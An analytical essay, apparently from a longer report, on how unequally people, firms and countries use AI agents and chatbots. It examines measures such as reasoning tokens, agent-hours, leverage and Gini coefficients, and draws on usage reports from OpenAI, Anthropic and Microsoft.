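A large gap in use doesn't show that practice causes the gap. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) reports that power users use seven times as much computing as typical users, but enthusiasts would use AI more even if practice taught them nothing. A better test would be to pay a random group of people to use agents heavily for three months, then compare them with everyone else a year later. If practice builds skill and skill encourages use, the paid group should still be delegating more and doing it better, even after a new model is released.

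### Could better models make skill unimportant?

Better models might remove most of the skill needed to direct agents. Olsen and Wood expected smarter robots to take over some of the problem solving and so reduce the human time each one needs. An agent that asks sensible questions before starting would also make up for a badly worded request. Sharp and colleagues cite the rapid growth of ChatGPT in low- and middle-income countries as an example of what plain-language interfaces can do. That growth is evidence about how many people use a chatbot, though, and directing agents is harder.

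AI may also supply expertise that used to be scarce. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) describes trials in which less experienced and less educated people gained the most from AI assistance. If this holds for agents, a clerk could do much of what a trained bookkeeper does, and clients would have more bookkeepers to choose from. But it would also help people who are already established. If Dana no longer needs years of training to do competent legal work, she can expand into tax law.

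Whether novices keep their advantage may depend on how independently the AI works. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models an economy in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass hard cases to more knowledgeable ones. In this model, AI that can only advise benefits the least knowledgeable, roughly because it answers questions they would otherwise have to take to an expert. Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, who can use it as a workforce, and it also produces more output overall. Evidence from chatbots that advise people may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of AI agents. Sharp and colleagues make a similar point about the trials in which AI helped novices catch up.

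If better models make skill unimportant, the gap in results between experienced and new users on the same plan should shrink with each generation of models, including on long jobs where the user has to decide what to ask for. If the gap shrinks only on short, well-defined tasks, skill still matters, and skilled users will move on to harder work.

### Owners and users

The people who gain the most from AI may not be those who use it best. Leigh argues that AI could make wages more equal while making total income less equal, because when AI takes over a worker's task, some of the income from that task goes to whoever owns the AI. He cites a model by Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth, and wealthy households receive most of the increase. If returns rose from 4% to 6%, a household with $2 million would get an extra $40,000 a year and one with $5,000 would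 get an extra $100, whether or not either knew how to use an AI agent. The richer household can reinvest its gain, so the gap widens over time.

Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, adds that spending on data centres is crowding out housing and manufacturing, which employ more people for the same amount of capital. He expects this to slow wage growth, though probably not to cause mass unemployment.

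Leigh is also concerned about the companies that sell AI. Factories used to buy their own machines, but most firms now rent AI from a few providers, which could end up collecting fees from the whole economy. Suppose Dana's five agents cost her $600 a day and earn her an extra $1,000. A provider with no competitors could raise its price until she kept almost none of the $400 difference, however skilled she was. Rival providers and models that people can download and run themselves limit this, though Sharp and colleagues point out that running those models well takes computing power and engineers. Competition between bookkeepers would also reduce Dana's share, but her clients would benefit.

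Here too, income differs from power. A pension saver may own a small piece of an AI company and have no say in whom it serves, while the company's executives can cut off a customer regardless of their wealth. The argument is therefore strongest when it is about control, as in the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5.

If owners are gaining more than users, providers' prices should stay well above their costs, and skilled users' incomes should rise much less than their output. Capital's share of income should also grow fastest in industries where agents do the most work. If instead prices fall towards cost and the gap widens between the best users and others who rent the same models, skill is the better explanation. Both could be true, since a provider and its best customers can split the gains and leave little for anyone else.

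### Organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the models' abilities do. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. A scientist who directs fifty agents can find more candidate drugs than her colleagues, but hers must go through the same slow trials.

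Slow institutions reduce the value of a head start and give others time to catch up. They also leave power with whoever controls the slow step, such as a regulator or a hospital's purchasing committee, and these people may barely use AI. But Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform, and a faster approval process would make a lead in discovery more valuable.

They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, differences in access should matter less over time, and the question becomes whether results depend on the person or on the organisation around them. Studying people who change jobs could help to answer it. If a skilled user gets the same results at a new employer with the same AI tools, much of her leverage is her own, but if her results fall to the level of her new colleagues, most of it came from the firm she left.

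## Measures: from counting users to measuring leverage and concentration

These theories are about leverage and power, but use is the easiest thing to count. An AI company automatically records how many messages Dana sends and how long her agents run, but it has no record of whether a letter one of those agents drafted persuaded a client to leave a rival. Researchers therefore rely on measures that range from counts of users to records of money and decisions, and a gap that is large on one measure may be small on another.

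### People, messages and regions

The share of people who use AI depends on how a survey defines a user. Someone whose only use was asking a chatbot one question two months ago counts as a user if the survey covers the past year, but not if it covers the past week. Either way, all users count equally, however much or how well they use AI. The share also can't exceed 100%, so once one group gets close to that limit, the gap narrows as the other group catches up, even if differences in how they use AI are growing.

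Use per person is total messages or hours divided by the number of people, and the result depends on whether non-users are counted. If ten people in a town of a hundred each send 50 messages a day and the rest send none, the average is 5 per resident and 50 per user. If another forty people sign up and each send five messages a day, the average per resident rises to 7 while the average per user falls to 14.

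A company can compare regions without revealing its totals. In the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) defines its usage index as follows:

usage index = region's share of Claude use ÷ region's share of the working-age population

A country with 1% of the working-age population and 2% of Claude use has an index of 2. If total use doubles while that country's use grows by half, its index falls to 1.5, even though its people use Claude more than before. The index also covers only one company's products, so a country where most people prefer ChatGPT will look as though it hardly uses AI. Because the index is an average, a country with a few Danas can have the same index as one with many Ruths.

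Anthropic calculates the index from a sample of conversations, so chance can make places appear to converge. If a small state happens to be over-represented in the August sample, its index will probably fall in November, while the index of an under-represented state will probably rise. The gap between them then shrinks even if nobody has changed their habits. Anthropic tried to correct for this by predicting each state's August index from its mix of jobs, which doesn't depend on which conversations were sampled.

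Short samples can also exaggerate inequality between individuals. Suppose two bookkeepers each give their agents one equally big job a week, one on Monday and the other on Thursday. In Monday's log, one looks like a heavy user and the other like a non-user, even though their use over the week is the same.

### Reasoning tokens and breadth of tools

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures depth by reasoning tokens per user, because models typically reason for longer about harder questions. This improves on counting messages, since a request to reconcile a year's accounts counts for more than a request for a synonym.

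But reasoning tokens measure how much reasoning the model does, and some of that reasoning may be wasted. A logic puzzle that Ruth sets for fun could take as much reasoning as a tax problem. A vague request may lead the model to work through five interpretations when a clear request would have allowed only one. If a new model needs fewer reasoning tokens for the same task, a person who switches to it and does the same work will seem to be using AI less.

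A person's total reasoning tokens equal the number of messages they send multiplied by the average number of reasoning tokens per message. If Ruth sends 100 messages that use 200 tokens each and Dana sends four that use 5,000 each, both have used 20,000, so it helps to publish both message counts and tokens per message. Researchers can't multiply the gap in messages by the gap in tokens per message to get the gap in totals, because the person at the 95th percentile for one is usually not the person at the 95th percentile for the other.

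OpenAI compared only its Plus subscribers, who all have the same standard access to reasoning models and tools. It acknowledges that this probably introduces selection bias. In a poorer country, someone who pays $20 a month may use AI much more than their neighbours. The comparison also leaves out subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan, so it probably understates the gap.

Total tokens, which include the text the model reads, are a broader count. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that the tokens used in work conversations rise only loosely with the hourly wage of the occupation that usually does the work. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. A question about whether two drugs interact is short, even though a lot can depend on the answer. Anthropic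 didn't adjust the counts for which model replied, so some of the differences may come from people's choice of model.

Breadth of tools is the number of different tools, such as search, data analysis or a coding agent, that a person has used in some period. OpenAI looks at tool use and the mix of tasks as well as reasoning tokens. Breadth can show that someone has never tried a feature that would help them. It can't distinguish a person who tried data analysis once from one who relies on it, and it gives a low score to people whose work needs only one tool. If a company lets the model pick tools, everyone's breadth may jump even if nobody has learned anything.

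### Actions per instruction and success rates

Researchers can measure how much work an AI agent does per instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) does this for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by counting the words Claude writes and the actions it takes after each user message. Actions include reading a file or running a command. If a user sends four messages and the agent takes 60 actions, the average is 15 actions per message.

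A high number can mean that Dana explained the job well, or that the agent got stuck and tried the same repair forty times. If she had put her four messages into one long brief, the number would have quadrupled for the same work. The study also covers only interactive sessions, so it would miss any work her agents do on a nightly schedule, which is the work that takes the least of her time.

The same study has Claude rate each user's expertise at the task, based on how precisely they frame instructions, what they ask Claude to verify, and whether they correct Claude more often than it corrects them. An accountant who has never written a program can rate as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce. This rating measures effective use better than any count does. But Claude judges both the user's expertise and the outcome from one transcript, so people may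 look more expert in sessions that happen to go well. Experiments can avoid this problem by estimating collaborative ability from tasks with known answers.

The success rate is the share of attempts in which people get what they wanted. Anthropic measures it in two ways. For "judged success", a model reads the transcript and decides whether the person achieved their goal. "Verified success" also requires firm evidence, such as code that passes its tests or a user who confirms that the job is done. Judged success can include attempts that look successful in the transcript but weren't. Verified success misses people who get what they want and leave without saying so, and Anthropic suspects that managers score well partly because they are more likely to confirm. Neither measure covers what happened afterwards, including whether anyone used the work.

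Success rates also depend on what people attempt. Suppose Ruth succeeds at 95% of tasks that would take her two minutes by hand, and Dana succeeds at 60% of tasks that would take her five hours. Ruth has the better success rate, but Dana saves about three hours of manual work per attempt on average, while Ruth saves less than two minutes. A fair comparison would have both of them attempt the same tasks.

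In its Economic Index report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users, within narrow task categories. This removes much of the bias from differences in task choice, but early adopters may still differ from later ones in other ways, and those who found Claude useless have mostly left.

### Agent-hours and leverage

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. This running time is ambiguous because it falls when the model is faster or the agent splits a job among several helpers, and rises when the task is more ambitious. It also differs from task length, meaning the time a person would need, since an agent might finish a five-hour job in ten minutes.

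Anthropic couldn't link agents' actions into sessions for customers who connect their own programs to Claude, so it sampled individual actions. Such a sample over-represents long jobs, because a job with 990 actions is 99 times as likely to appear in it as a job with ten.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) compares the hours agents work with the hours employees work. If Dana works eight hours and her five agents run for six hours each, the ratio is 30 to 8, or 3.75. In the attention model, this ratio is 1/v if she does nothing but direct agents.

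An hour of an agent's time may contain very little work. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for a person. If waiting time counts, Dana accumulates the most agent-hours on the days when she is slowest to reply. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

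The study also estimates how long people would need to read everything their agents write. Hochstein gives the assumptions, which are 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. That works out as:

hours of reading = tokens ÷ 20,000

An agent that writes a million tokens in a day produces 50 hours of reading, and Dana has five agents.

Leverage needs more information than any of these measures contain. Suppose each job would take H hours by hand, the agent succeeds at a share s of the jobs, and the person spends h hours on each one, including the failures. Then:

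leverage = s × H ÷ h

If H is ten hours, h is one hour and s is 0.8, Dana's leverage is 8. Counting only the jobs that worked would give 10 or more. The formula assumes she notices failures and gets nothing from them, but an error she misses may do more harm than the job was worth.

H is the hardest part to measure because nobody did the work by hand. A model can estimate it from the transcript, as METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did for its own staff's coding sessions. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) found that the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of 34 human estimates, with some larger misses. So an estimated leverage of 10 for one job might really be 4, or 25. Averaging over hundreds of jobs will cancel out random errors but not systematic ones. If the model overestimates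 H more for long jobs than for short ones, it will exaggerate the gap between people who delegate long jobs and people who don't.

Leverage also depends on whose hours H represents. Suppose a set of accounts would take Dana ten hours by hand and Ruth twenty, and each now finishes it with one hour of directing agents. Measured against their own manual speeds, Dana has a leverage of 10 and Ruth 20, although they produce the same work in the same time. Their own speeds are the right baseline for measuring how much AI has helped each of them. Comparing how much they get done requires a common baseline, such as the time a competent professional would take, which Anthropic's Economic Index uses.

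Finally, people wouldn't have done some of the work without AI. When Anthropic surveyed its own engineers and researchers, they put 27% of their Claude-assisted work in that category. If Dana would never have spent ten hours on a chart of her clients' late payments, the chart is worth less than ten hours to her, and counting it as ten hours overstates her leverage.

### Money and decisions

The study of agentic coding estimates what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace and calibrates the estimates against real job postings. Anthropic considers these estimates too coarse to take literally and uses them mainly to compare tasks. The price of the work may also differ a lot from what anyone earns from it.

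Suppose Dana has 40 clients who each pay $1,000 a month. With agents she can serve 120, but competition brings her fee down to $400. She does three times as much work, but her revenue rises only from $40,000 to $48,000. If her agents cost $12,000 a month, she is $4,000 a month worse off, while her original 40 clients save $24,000 in total. She may still be right to use agents, because rivals who used them might otherwise have taken her clients. Whether she has gained depends on whether we compare her income with last year's or with what she would have earned if everyone but her had agents.

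The share of contests a person wins, such as bids, lawsuits or votes, is an obvious but flawed measure of their influence over decisions. A lawyer can raise that share by taking only easy cases, and a committee member who always votes with the majority wins every vote but may never have changed an outcome. People also win for reasons unrelated to AI, such as money or a friendship with the chair. Finally, the measure counts every contest equally, though a vote on who may practise as a bookkeeper matters more than one on the date of the next meeting.

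### Three ways to summarise inequality

Three measures are commonly used to summarize how equally any of these quantities is spread. The first is the Gini coefficient, which is based on the Lorenz curve. With people ordered from the lightest user to the heaviest, the Lorenz curve shows the share of all use that the first 10% account for, then the first 20%, and so on. It would be a straight diagonal if everyone used AI equally. Our World in Data's *What is the Gini coefficient* explains that the coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal.

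*On the bias of the Gini coefficient estimator for zero-truncated Poisson distributions* (2025) uses an equivalent definition that is easier to calculate with. The Gini coefficient is the average absolute difference in use between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average use. If three people use agents for 1, 2 and 9 hours a week, the average difference is 3.56 hours (counting the cases where the same person is picked twice) and the average use is 4 hours, so the coefficient is 0.44.

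The coefficient stays the same if everyone's use is multiplied by the same number, a property Van Kerm lists as scale invariance. This makes the coefficient convenient for comparing countries or years, but it would miss heavy users' growing advantage under Hirshleifer's difference formula.

The second summary statistic is the top share, such as the percentage of all use that comes from the heaviest 5% of users. It measures concentration more directly than the Gini coefficient does, but the top 5% of a million users is still 50,000 people. For questions about power, the share held by the top ten individuals or firms is a better measure.

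The third measure is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. For reasoning tokens per user, for example, the 95th percentile is the amount that 5% of users exceed. The ratio is easy to understand. A few extreme accounts can't distort it, so it also misses changes at the very top. If the heaviest 1% of users increased their use a hundredfold, the ratio wouldn't change.

### How access and use combine

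Companies' logs contain only users, so a Gini coefficient from them leaves out everyone who doesn't use AI. Suppose a share p of the population uses AI, the average user uses an amount m, and the Gini coefficient among users is G. Average use across the whole population is then pm. If we pick two people at random, there are three possibilities:

- With probability p², both are users, and by the definition of G the average difference between them is 2Gm.
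- With probability 2p(1 − p), one is a user and the other isn't, and the average difference is m.
- With probability (1 − p)², neither is a user, and the difference is zero.

The average difference is therefore 2p²Gm + 2p(1 − p)m. Dividing by twice the average use, 2pm, gives pG + 1 − p, which is the same as:

overall Gini = 1 − p(1 − G)

If everybody uses AI, the overall Gini coefficient equals G, the coefficient among users. If all users use it equally, the overall coefficient is 1 − p, the share of people who don't use it. Andrea asked on a statistics forum, in *Gini index interpretation*, whether a Gini coefficient of 0.6 for the time parents spend with their children meant that 60% of parents spent none. That would be true only if all the other parents spent the same amount. If G among those other parents were 0.4, a third of all parents would spend none.

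Like the separate Gini coefficient the World Bank lists that excludes people with no income, a Gini coefficient for AI use can reasonably exclude non-users. But it then measures inequality in effective use among users, so it isn't comparable with a coefficient that covers the whole population.

To put numbers in, take the sevenfold ratio that OpenAI reports between its power users and its typical users. A ratio alone doesn't determine G, so we have to assume a shape for the distribution. A common choice for quantities that many people have a little of and a few have a lot of is the log-normal, in which the logarithm of use follows a bell curve. In a bell curve the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is:

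σ = ln 7 ÷ 1.645 ≈ 1.18

Writing Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, the standard results for a log-normal distribution are:

G = 2Φ(σ/√2) − 1 ≈ 0.60

share of the top 5% = Φ(σ − 1.645) ≈ 32%

If half the population uses AI and G is 0.6, the overall Gini coefficient is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.80. If use spreads to 90% of people and G stays the same, the overall coefficient falls to 0.64. But if G also rises to 0.75, it falls only to about 0.78, because greater inequality among users cancels most of the effect of wider access. For G to reach 0.75, the sevenfold ratio would have to grow to about 14.5.

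The log-normal shape is an assumption, and a different one changes the results a lot. In a Pareto distribution, which economists often use for large fortunes, extreme values are much more common. The same sevenfold ratio fits both:

| Assumed shape | Gini among users | Share of top 5% | Share of top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 0.60 | 32% | 13% |
| Pareto | 0.73 | 63% | 49% |

The top 1% account for an eighth of all use in the first case and about half in the second. A company could settle this by publishing the share of use by its top users. The sevenfold ratio covers only reasoning tokens used by Plus subscribers, so applying it to all AI users is a further assumption.

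p and G also don't move independently. Suppose the 40% of people who start using AI each send it one message a year. Total use hardly changes, so the overall Gini coefficient stays at about 0.80. But G among users jumps from 0.60 to 0.78, because the logs now include many people who almost never use AI. Anyone who saw only the logs might conclude that heavy users were using AI much more than before, although existing users' habits hadn't changed. Following the same accounts over time would avoid this mistake.

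### People, firms and states

All of these calculations also depend on the unit. If 100 bookkeepers each run five agents, the Gini coefficient across people is zero. But if 91 of them work for one firm and the other nine work alone, the coefficient across the ten businesses is 0.81, and the largest firm runs 91% of the agents. The right unit depends on who decides what the agents do. If the firm's owner chooses its clients and prices, the right unit is the firm.

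Anthropic's report on learning curves found that its usage index had become more even across US states since August 2025 but slightly less even across countries. The calculation gives each state or country the same weight regardless of population, and it can't detect inequality within them.

The Gini coefficient is awkward to split into inequality within firms and inequality between them when the firms overlap, for example when some employees of a light-using firm use more AI than some employees of a heavy-using one. Heikkuri and Schief (2026), in *Subgroup Decomposition of the Gini Coefficient*, derive a formula for the two parts from general principles that any such split should satisfy. The split between users and non-users avoids the problem because every non-user ranks below every user. *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* (2026) similarly finds that the Gini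 coefficient behaves as if it could be split cleanly where the ranking between groups is stable.

### Four layers between use and power

Even when use is measured in the right unit, heavy use may be wasteful, and a productive user's gains may go mostly to her clients or employer. It helps to measure four things separately: use, the result per unit of use, the gain, and control over others.

Gaps can shrink or grow from one layer to the next. Suppose Dana uses AI seven times as much as Ruth, and each doubling of use raises finished work by 41%. Dana then finishes 2.6 times as much. If each doubling of finished work raises income by 41%, she earns 1.6 times as much. But if both spend their incomes on a contest in which spending counts heavily (r = 3 in Tullock's formula), Dana wins 81% of the time. I chose these rates only for illustration, and none of them can be inferred from the sevenfold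 gap in use.

A measure of use should give the same number to two people who do the same things with AI. Reasoning tokens roughly meet this test for people using the same model in the same month, but not across models. The measure should also cover all of a person's accounts. Otherwise, someone who uses one company's chatbot at home and another's agents at work will look like two light users.

A measure of results per unit of use should have a judge other than the user or the AI that did the work. It should count use as the person's time, including time spent on checking and failed attempts, and compare people on the same tasks or on tasks of known difficulty. Actions per instruction don't qualify, because an action isn't a result. Verified success comes closer when the evidence is an independent test that existed before the agent started work.

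To measure gain, researchers have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, which they can do with random assignment or a staggered rollout like that of Norway's broadband. They also have to subtract the cost of the AI and trace where the money went. In the example of the 120 clients, they would find a loss if they studied only Dana's income, but a large gain if they studied the whole county.

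Showing that AI gave someone control over others requires a dispute and evidence that it would have ended differently without that person's use of AI. Suppose Dana's agents draft new rules for the trade. If every bookkeeper on the committee likes them, she has been useful without controlling anyone. If the committee adopts them over the objections of most bookkeepers, and would have rejected them without the hundred pages of supporting analysis that her agents wrote, her use of AI gave her power. That power is concentrated only if a few people like her win a large share of such disputes and keep winning them.

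## Usage logs from AI companies: how deeply people use the same tools, and with what success

AI companies' usage logs provide good evidence of unequal use, weaker evidence of unequal results, and almost no evidence about power. But unlike any experiment, they cover millions of people doing their ordinary work.

### Subscribers on the same plan

OpenAI's January 2026 report on the capability overhang compared people who pay $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus. Power users used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber. They sent more messages, and they also used almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message because the model spent longer on their requests. Some of those requests, such as logic puzzles, may have been only for fun.

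The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus subscriber, and more than five times as many per message. These figures exclude Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, which its engineers and researchers rely on more than ChatGPT. OpenAI takes the fifteenfold gap as a sign that the sevenfold figure understates the overhang. But its employees use ChatGPT for full-time jobs at the company that makes it. They also have no usage limits, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a paper written entirely by OpenAI staff and contractors. Plus subscribers do have limits, so part of the fifteenfold gap comes from a difference in access. The sevenfold gap is better evidence of how differently people use the same product.

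Elsewhere OpenAI goes further and concludes that power users "can produce more economically valuable work" because they use more computing on a wider range of tasks. This may be true, but token counts can't establish it, and OpenAI makes money when people use more. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, OpenAI executive Simo predicts that the leader in AI will be whichever company turns its research into products people find useful. Willison (2026) quotes the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who thinks that talk of a capability gap lets OpenAI avoid saying that it lacks clear product-market fit. On this view, most people skip the advanced features because they don't need them.

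Training people to use the advanced features could help decide between these explanations. If people lack skill, they should keep using the features once they learn how. If they lack a reason to use them, their use should drop back to its old level within a few weeks.

The same report found that among people who had used ChatGPT Enterprise in the past month, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Their employers pay for the product, so cost to the employee can't explain this. But OpenAI didn't separate employees who don't need data analysis from those who would save hours with it if they knew it was there.

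### The move to agents

Reasoning tokens in ChatGPT mostly measure conversations. Johnston and colleagues studied delegation more directly by comparing people with personal accounts, people with organisational accounts, and OpenAI staff in the weeks before June 11, 2026.

| | Personal accounts | Organisational accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
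| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a "skill" that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Output tokens are the text the models write in Codex and ChatGPT combined. A skill is a reusable set of instructions for a particular kind of job, sometimes with software attached.

Fewer than 1% of people with personal accounts used Codex, but they generated at least 16.5% of the output tokens from those accounts. On average, they must have generated at least about twenty times as many tokens as people who only chatted. The same calculation for organisations gives a ratio of at least eight. These ratios overstate the difference in useful work, because an agent writes a lot of text before it produces a result. Personal accounts also range from the free plan to the expensive Pro plan,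 so some of the twentyfold gap comes from access.

Unlike the sevenfold ratio, these figures give a minimum for concentration. If fewer than 1% of people generate 16.5% of the tokens, the heaviest 1% must generate at least that much. The log-normal curve that fits the sevenfold ratio implies a 13% share for the heaviest 1%, so the true distribution across personal accounts probably has a longer tail than the curve, although the 16.5% figure covers a different measure and more plans.

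A similar pattern holds within occupations. Among engineers with organisational accounts, the average engineer generated 26.8% of their tokens with Codex, yet Codex accounted for 88.3% of all the engineers' tokens, so the engineers who rely on Codex must generate far more tokens than the rest. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%.

Outside OpenAI, about two thirds of Codex users never had two agents running at the same time, and most of the others never had more than two. At OpenAI, 28.6% of users had at least five running at once at some point in the week. An overlap of 30 seconds was enough to count, so this figure includes people who only tried directing five agents, and fewer will do it all day.

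OpenAI's staff are useful for studying differences in use because they all have unlimited access to the strongest models the company offers for work. On June 11 the median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 agent-hours a day, roughly equivalent to three agents working around the clock. That is a 28-fold gap among people with equal access, but they had different jobs, and a researcher who runs long experiments has more work for an agent than a recruiter does.

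Running time grew fastest in percentage terms among lighter users, but the heaviest users added the most hours. Lighter users were therefore catching up if we use Hirshleifer's formula in which a contest depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, but falling further behind if we use the one in which it depends on the difference.

OpenAI's internal usage also shows how quickly a gap in adoption can close. In January, its engineers already generated more than half of their tokens with Codex, while the legal and recruiting teams hardly used it. By early April the later adopters were generating about 20% of their tokens with Codex, and within another month about 75%. During this time the company ran training sessions, and colleagues shared what they had learned. Hargittai's internet users had no such help, and most firms don't either.

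Departments that adopted the same tool still used it unequally. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median legal employee's monthly output tokens grew 13-fold, while the median researcher's grew more than 50-fold. The ratio of the researcher's output to the legal employee's thus rose almost fourfold while both groups were switching to agents.

People are also delegating longer jobs. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request would have taken an experienced person. The share of Codex users with personal accounts who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The sample includes only people who let OpenAI train on their data, and the estimates cover the work people requested, whether or not Codex completed it.

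### Companies

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares companies the way the January report compared individuals. Each month, OpenAI ranks its enterprise customers by output tokens per active user. In January 2026, "frontier firms", the top 10%, generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as firms in the middle of the ranking, and by June they generated 8.3 times as many. The gap was largest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and smallest in manufacturing, at 5.3 times. An earlier OpenAI comparison, which VentureBeat reported, found that firms at the 95th percentile sent only about twice as many messages per employee as the median firm.

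OpenAI ranks firms afresh each month, so the frontier firms in June may not be the same ones as in January, and the threefold increase over those five months doesn't by itself show that particular firms are pulling ahead. A company that had agents rewrite its entire codebase in June might be a frontier firm that month and an ordinary one by August. Power could concentrate through use only if mostly the same firms stayed ahead. OpenAI could easily check this by publishing how many of January's frontier firms were still in the top 10% in June.

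The switch to agents could also explain most of the increase. By June, Codex generated 64% of enterprise output tokens. Organisational Codex users generate at least eight times as many tokens as other users, so a firm where everyone used Codex like the average Codex user would generate at least eight times as many tokens per user as a firm where nobody did. That is about the size of the gap OpenAI found, and it could arise even if everyone directed agents equally well. Frontier firms also use more of the features that make agents useful. In a typical week, 19% of their active users use skills, compared with 3% at typical firms.

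Frontier firms have the same models as everyone else, as OpenAI emphasises, but not necessarily the same amount of access. OpenAI sells some of its services by usage, so that customers can "spend more as they find more value", and a firm with a larger budget can buy more tokens. The comparison also covers only OpenAI's products, so a software company whose engineers work in Claude Code will look like a light user of AI. OpenAI accepts that tokens are an imperfect measure of business value.

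Firms that have had AI for a while keep increasing their use. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT Enterprise customers generated about seven times as many output tokens in March 2026 as in June 2025. Firms that were already customers in June 2025 generated nearly four times as many as they had then. They therefore contributed about half of the growth (3 of the 6 units added, if total use in June 2025 is 1), which a count of firms with access would have missed.

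Chatterji and colleagues also found that American public companies that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and more valuable than those that didn't, and spent relatively more on research. This difference matters more for concentration than the sevenfold gap between subscribers, because these firms already have the customers, money and lawyers to turn extra output into market share. The comparison doesn't show that AI made them large. Some of the companies counted as non-adopters may use another firm's AI, or ChatGPT outside an enterprise account.

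OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that six months after their company adopted ChatGPT, early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than executives did. OpenAI suggests that younger workers may have a comparative advantage in using AI. They may also do more of the writing and research that ChatGPT helps with. If an executive asks three analysts for plans and each uses ChatGPT to write one, the log contains only the analysts' messages, even though the executive decides which plan the company follows.

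### Countries and states

In its January comparison of more than 70 countries, OpenAI found that ChatGPT Plus subscribers in the leading countries use three times as many reasoning tokens each as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. Vietnam and Pakistan also ranked near the top for use of agents and other advanced tools.

People in these countries may use AI in unusually sophisticated ways, but the same result could appear if only the keenest people there subscribe. Suppose two countries each have 100 people who, if they subscribed, would use 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 units of AI a day. In the richer country, the keenest 50 subscribe and average 75.5 units. In the poorer country, a $20 subscription is a large part of a month's pay, so only the keenest ten subscribe, and they average 95.5. The poorer country seems to use AI more deeply, although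 its people are no more interested in AI and it uses only about a quarter as much per resident.

Anthropic's usage index divides usage by the working-age population instead of the number of subscribers, which produces a very different ranking from OpenAI's. An earlier edition ranked Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea highest. OpenAI's ranking measures how much paying users do with AI, while Anthropic's mostly measures how many people use it. Anthropic's researchers also found that people in poorer countries sometimes used Claude for more complex work. They offered the same explanation, that where few people have adopted AI, technical early adopters make up most of the users.

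How much countries differ also depends on the activity. OpenAI found that people in Singapore, the leading country for coding, sent more than three times as many coding messages as people in a typical country. For information and creative media, the leaders sent only 46% more. Use of data analysis, Codex and other advanced tools was two to four times higher in leading countries than in the typical one, while use of voice, image generation and search was fairly even. The history of the internet would lead one to expect this pattern, in which easy features spread evenly and harder ones don't. But Singapore may lead in coding just because it has more programmers.

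Anthropic reported in the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index that American states were becoming more alike in how much they used Claude. The researchers added up every state's use per working-age resident and found that the top five states' share of the total fell from 30% in August 2025 to 24% in February 2026. If all states used Claude equally, the share would be about 10%. But convergence had slowed, and Anthropic estimated that at the new rate states would reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, up from two to five in its January estimate. The estimate nearly doubled in one quarter, so it isn't reliable enough to plan around, and part of the early convergence may have come from chance differences in the samples.

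Use of Claude became slightly more concentrated, with the top 20 countries' share, adjusted for population, rising from 45% to 48%. This covers only Claude, but Microsoft figures cited in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) point in the same direction. They show that in the second half of 2025, AI adoption rose only half as quickly in the Global South as it did in the Global North.

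Daepp and Slaughter studied what people in different countries use AI for by having a model sort 686,722 chatbot conversations by purpose. The conversations came from a sample of 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories who had used Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot at least five times between April and September 2024. In two thirds of the countries, schoolwork was the main use for most people. Schoolwork was more common in poorer countries (a rank correlation of −0.64 with income per person, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Paid work was also more common in poorer countries, but the correlation was weaker (−0.38). Leisure was more common in richer countries (0.69).

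This is nearly the reverse of what van Deursen and van Dijk found in the Netherlands, where people with less education spent more of their online time on games. If schoolwork and paid work count as beneficial uses, AI's second-level divide might favour poorer countries. But the study compares countries, not rich and poor people within them. In a country where few people used chatbots in 2024, those who did may well have been university students. "Schooling" also includes both asking for an explanation of photosynthesis and asking the chatbot to write an essay.

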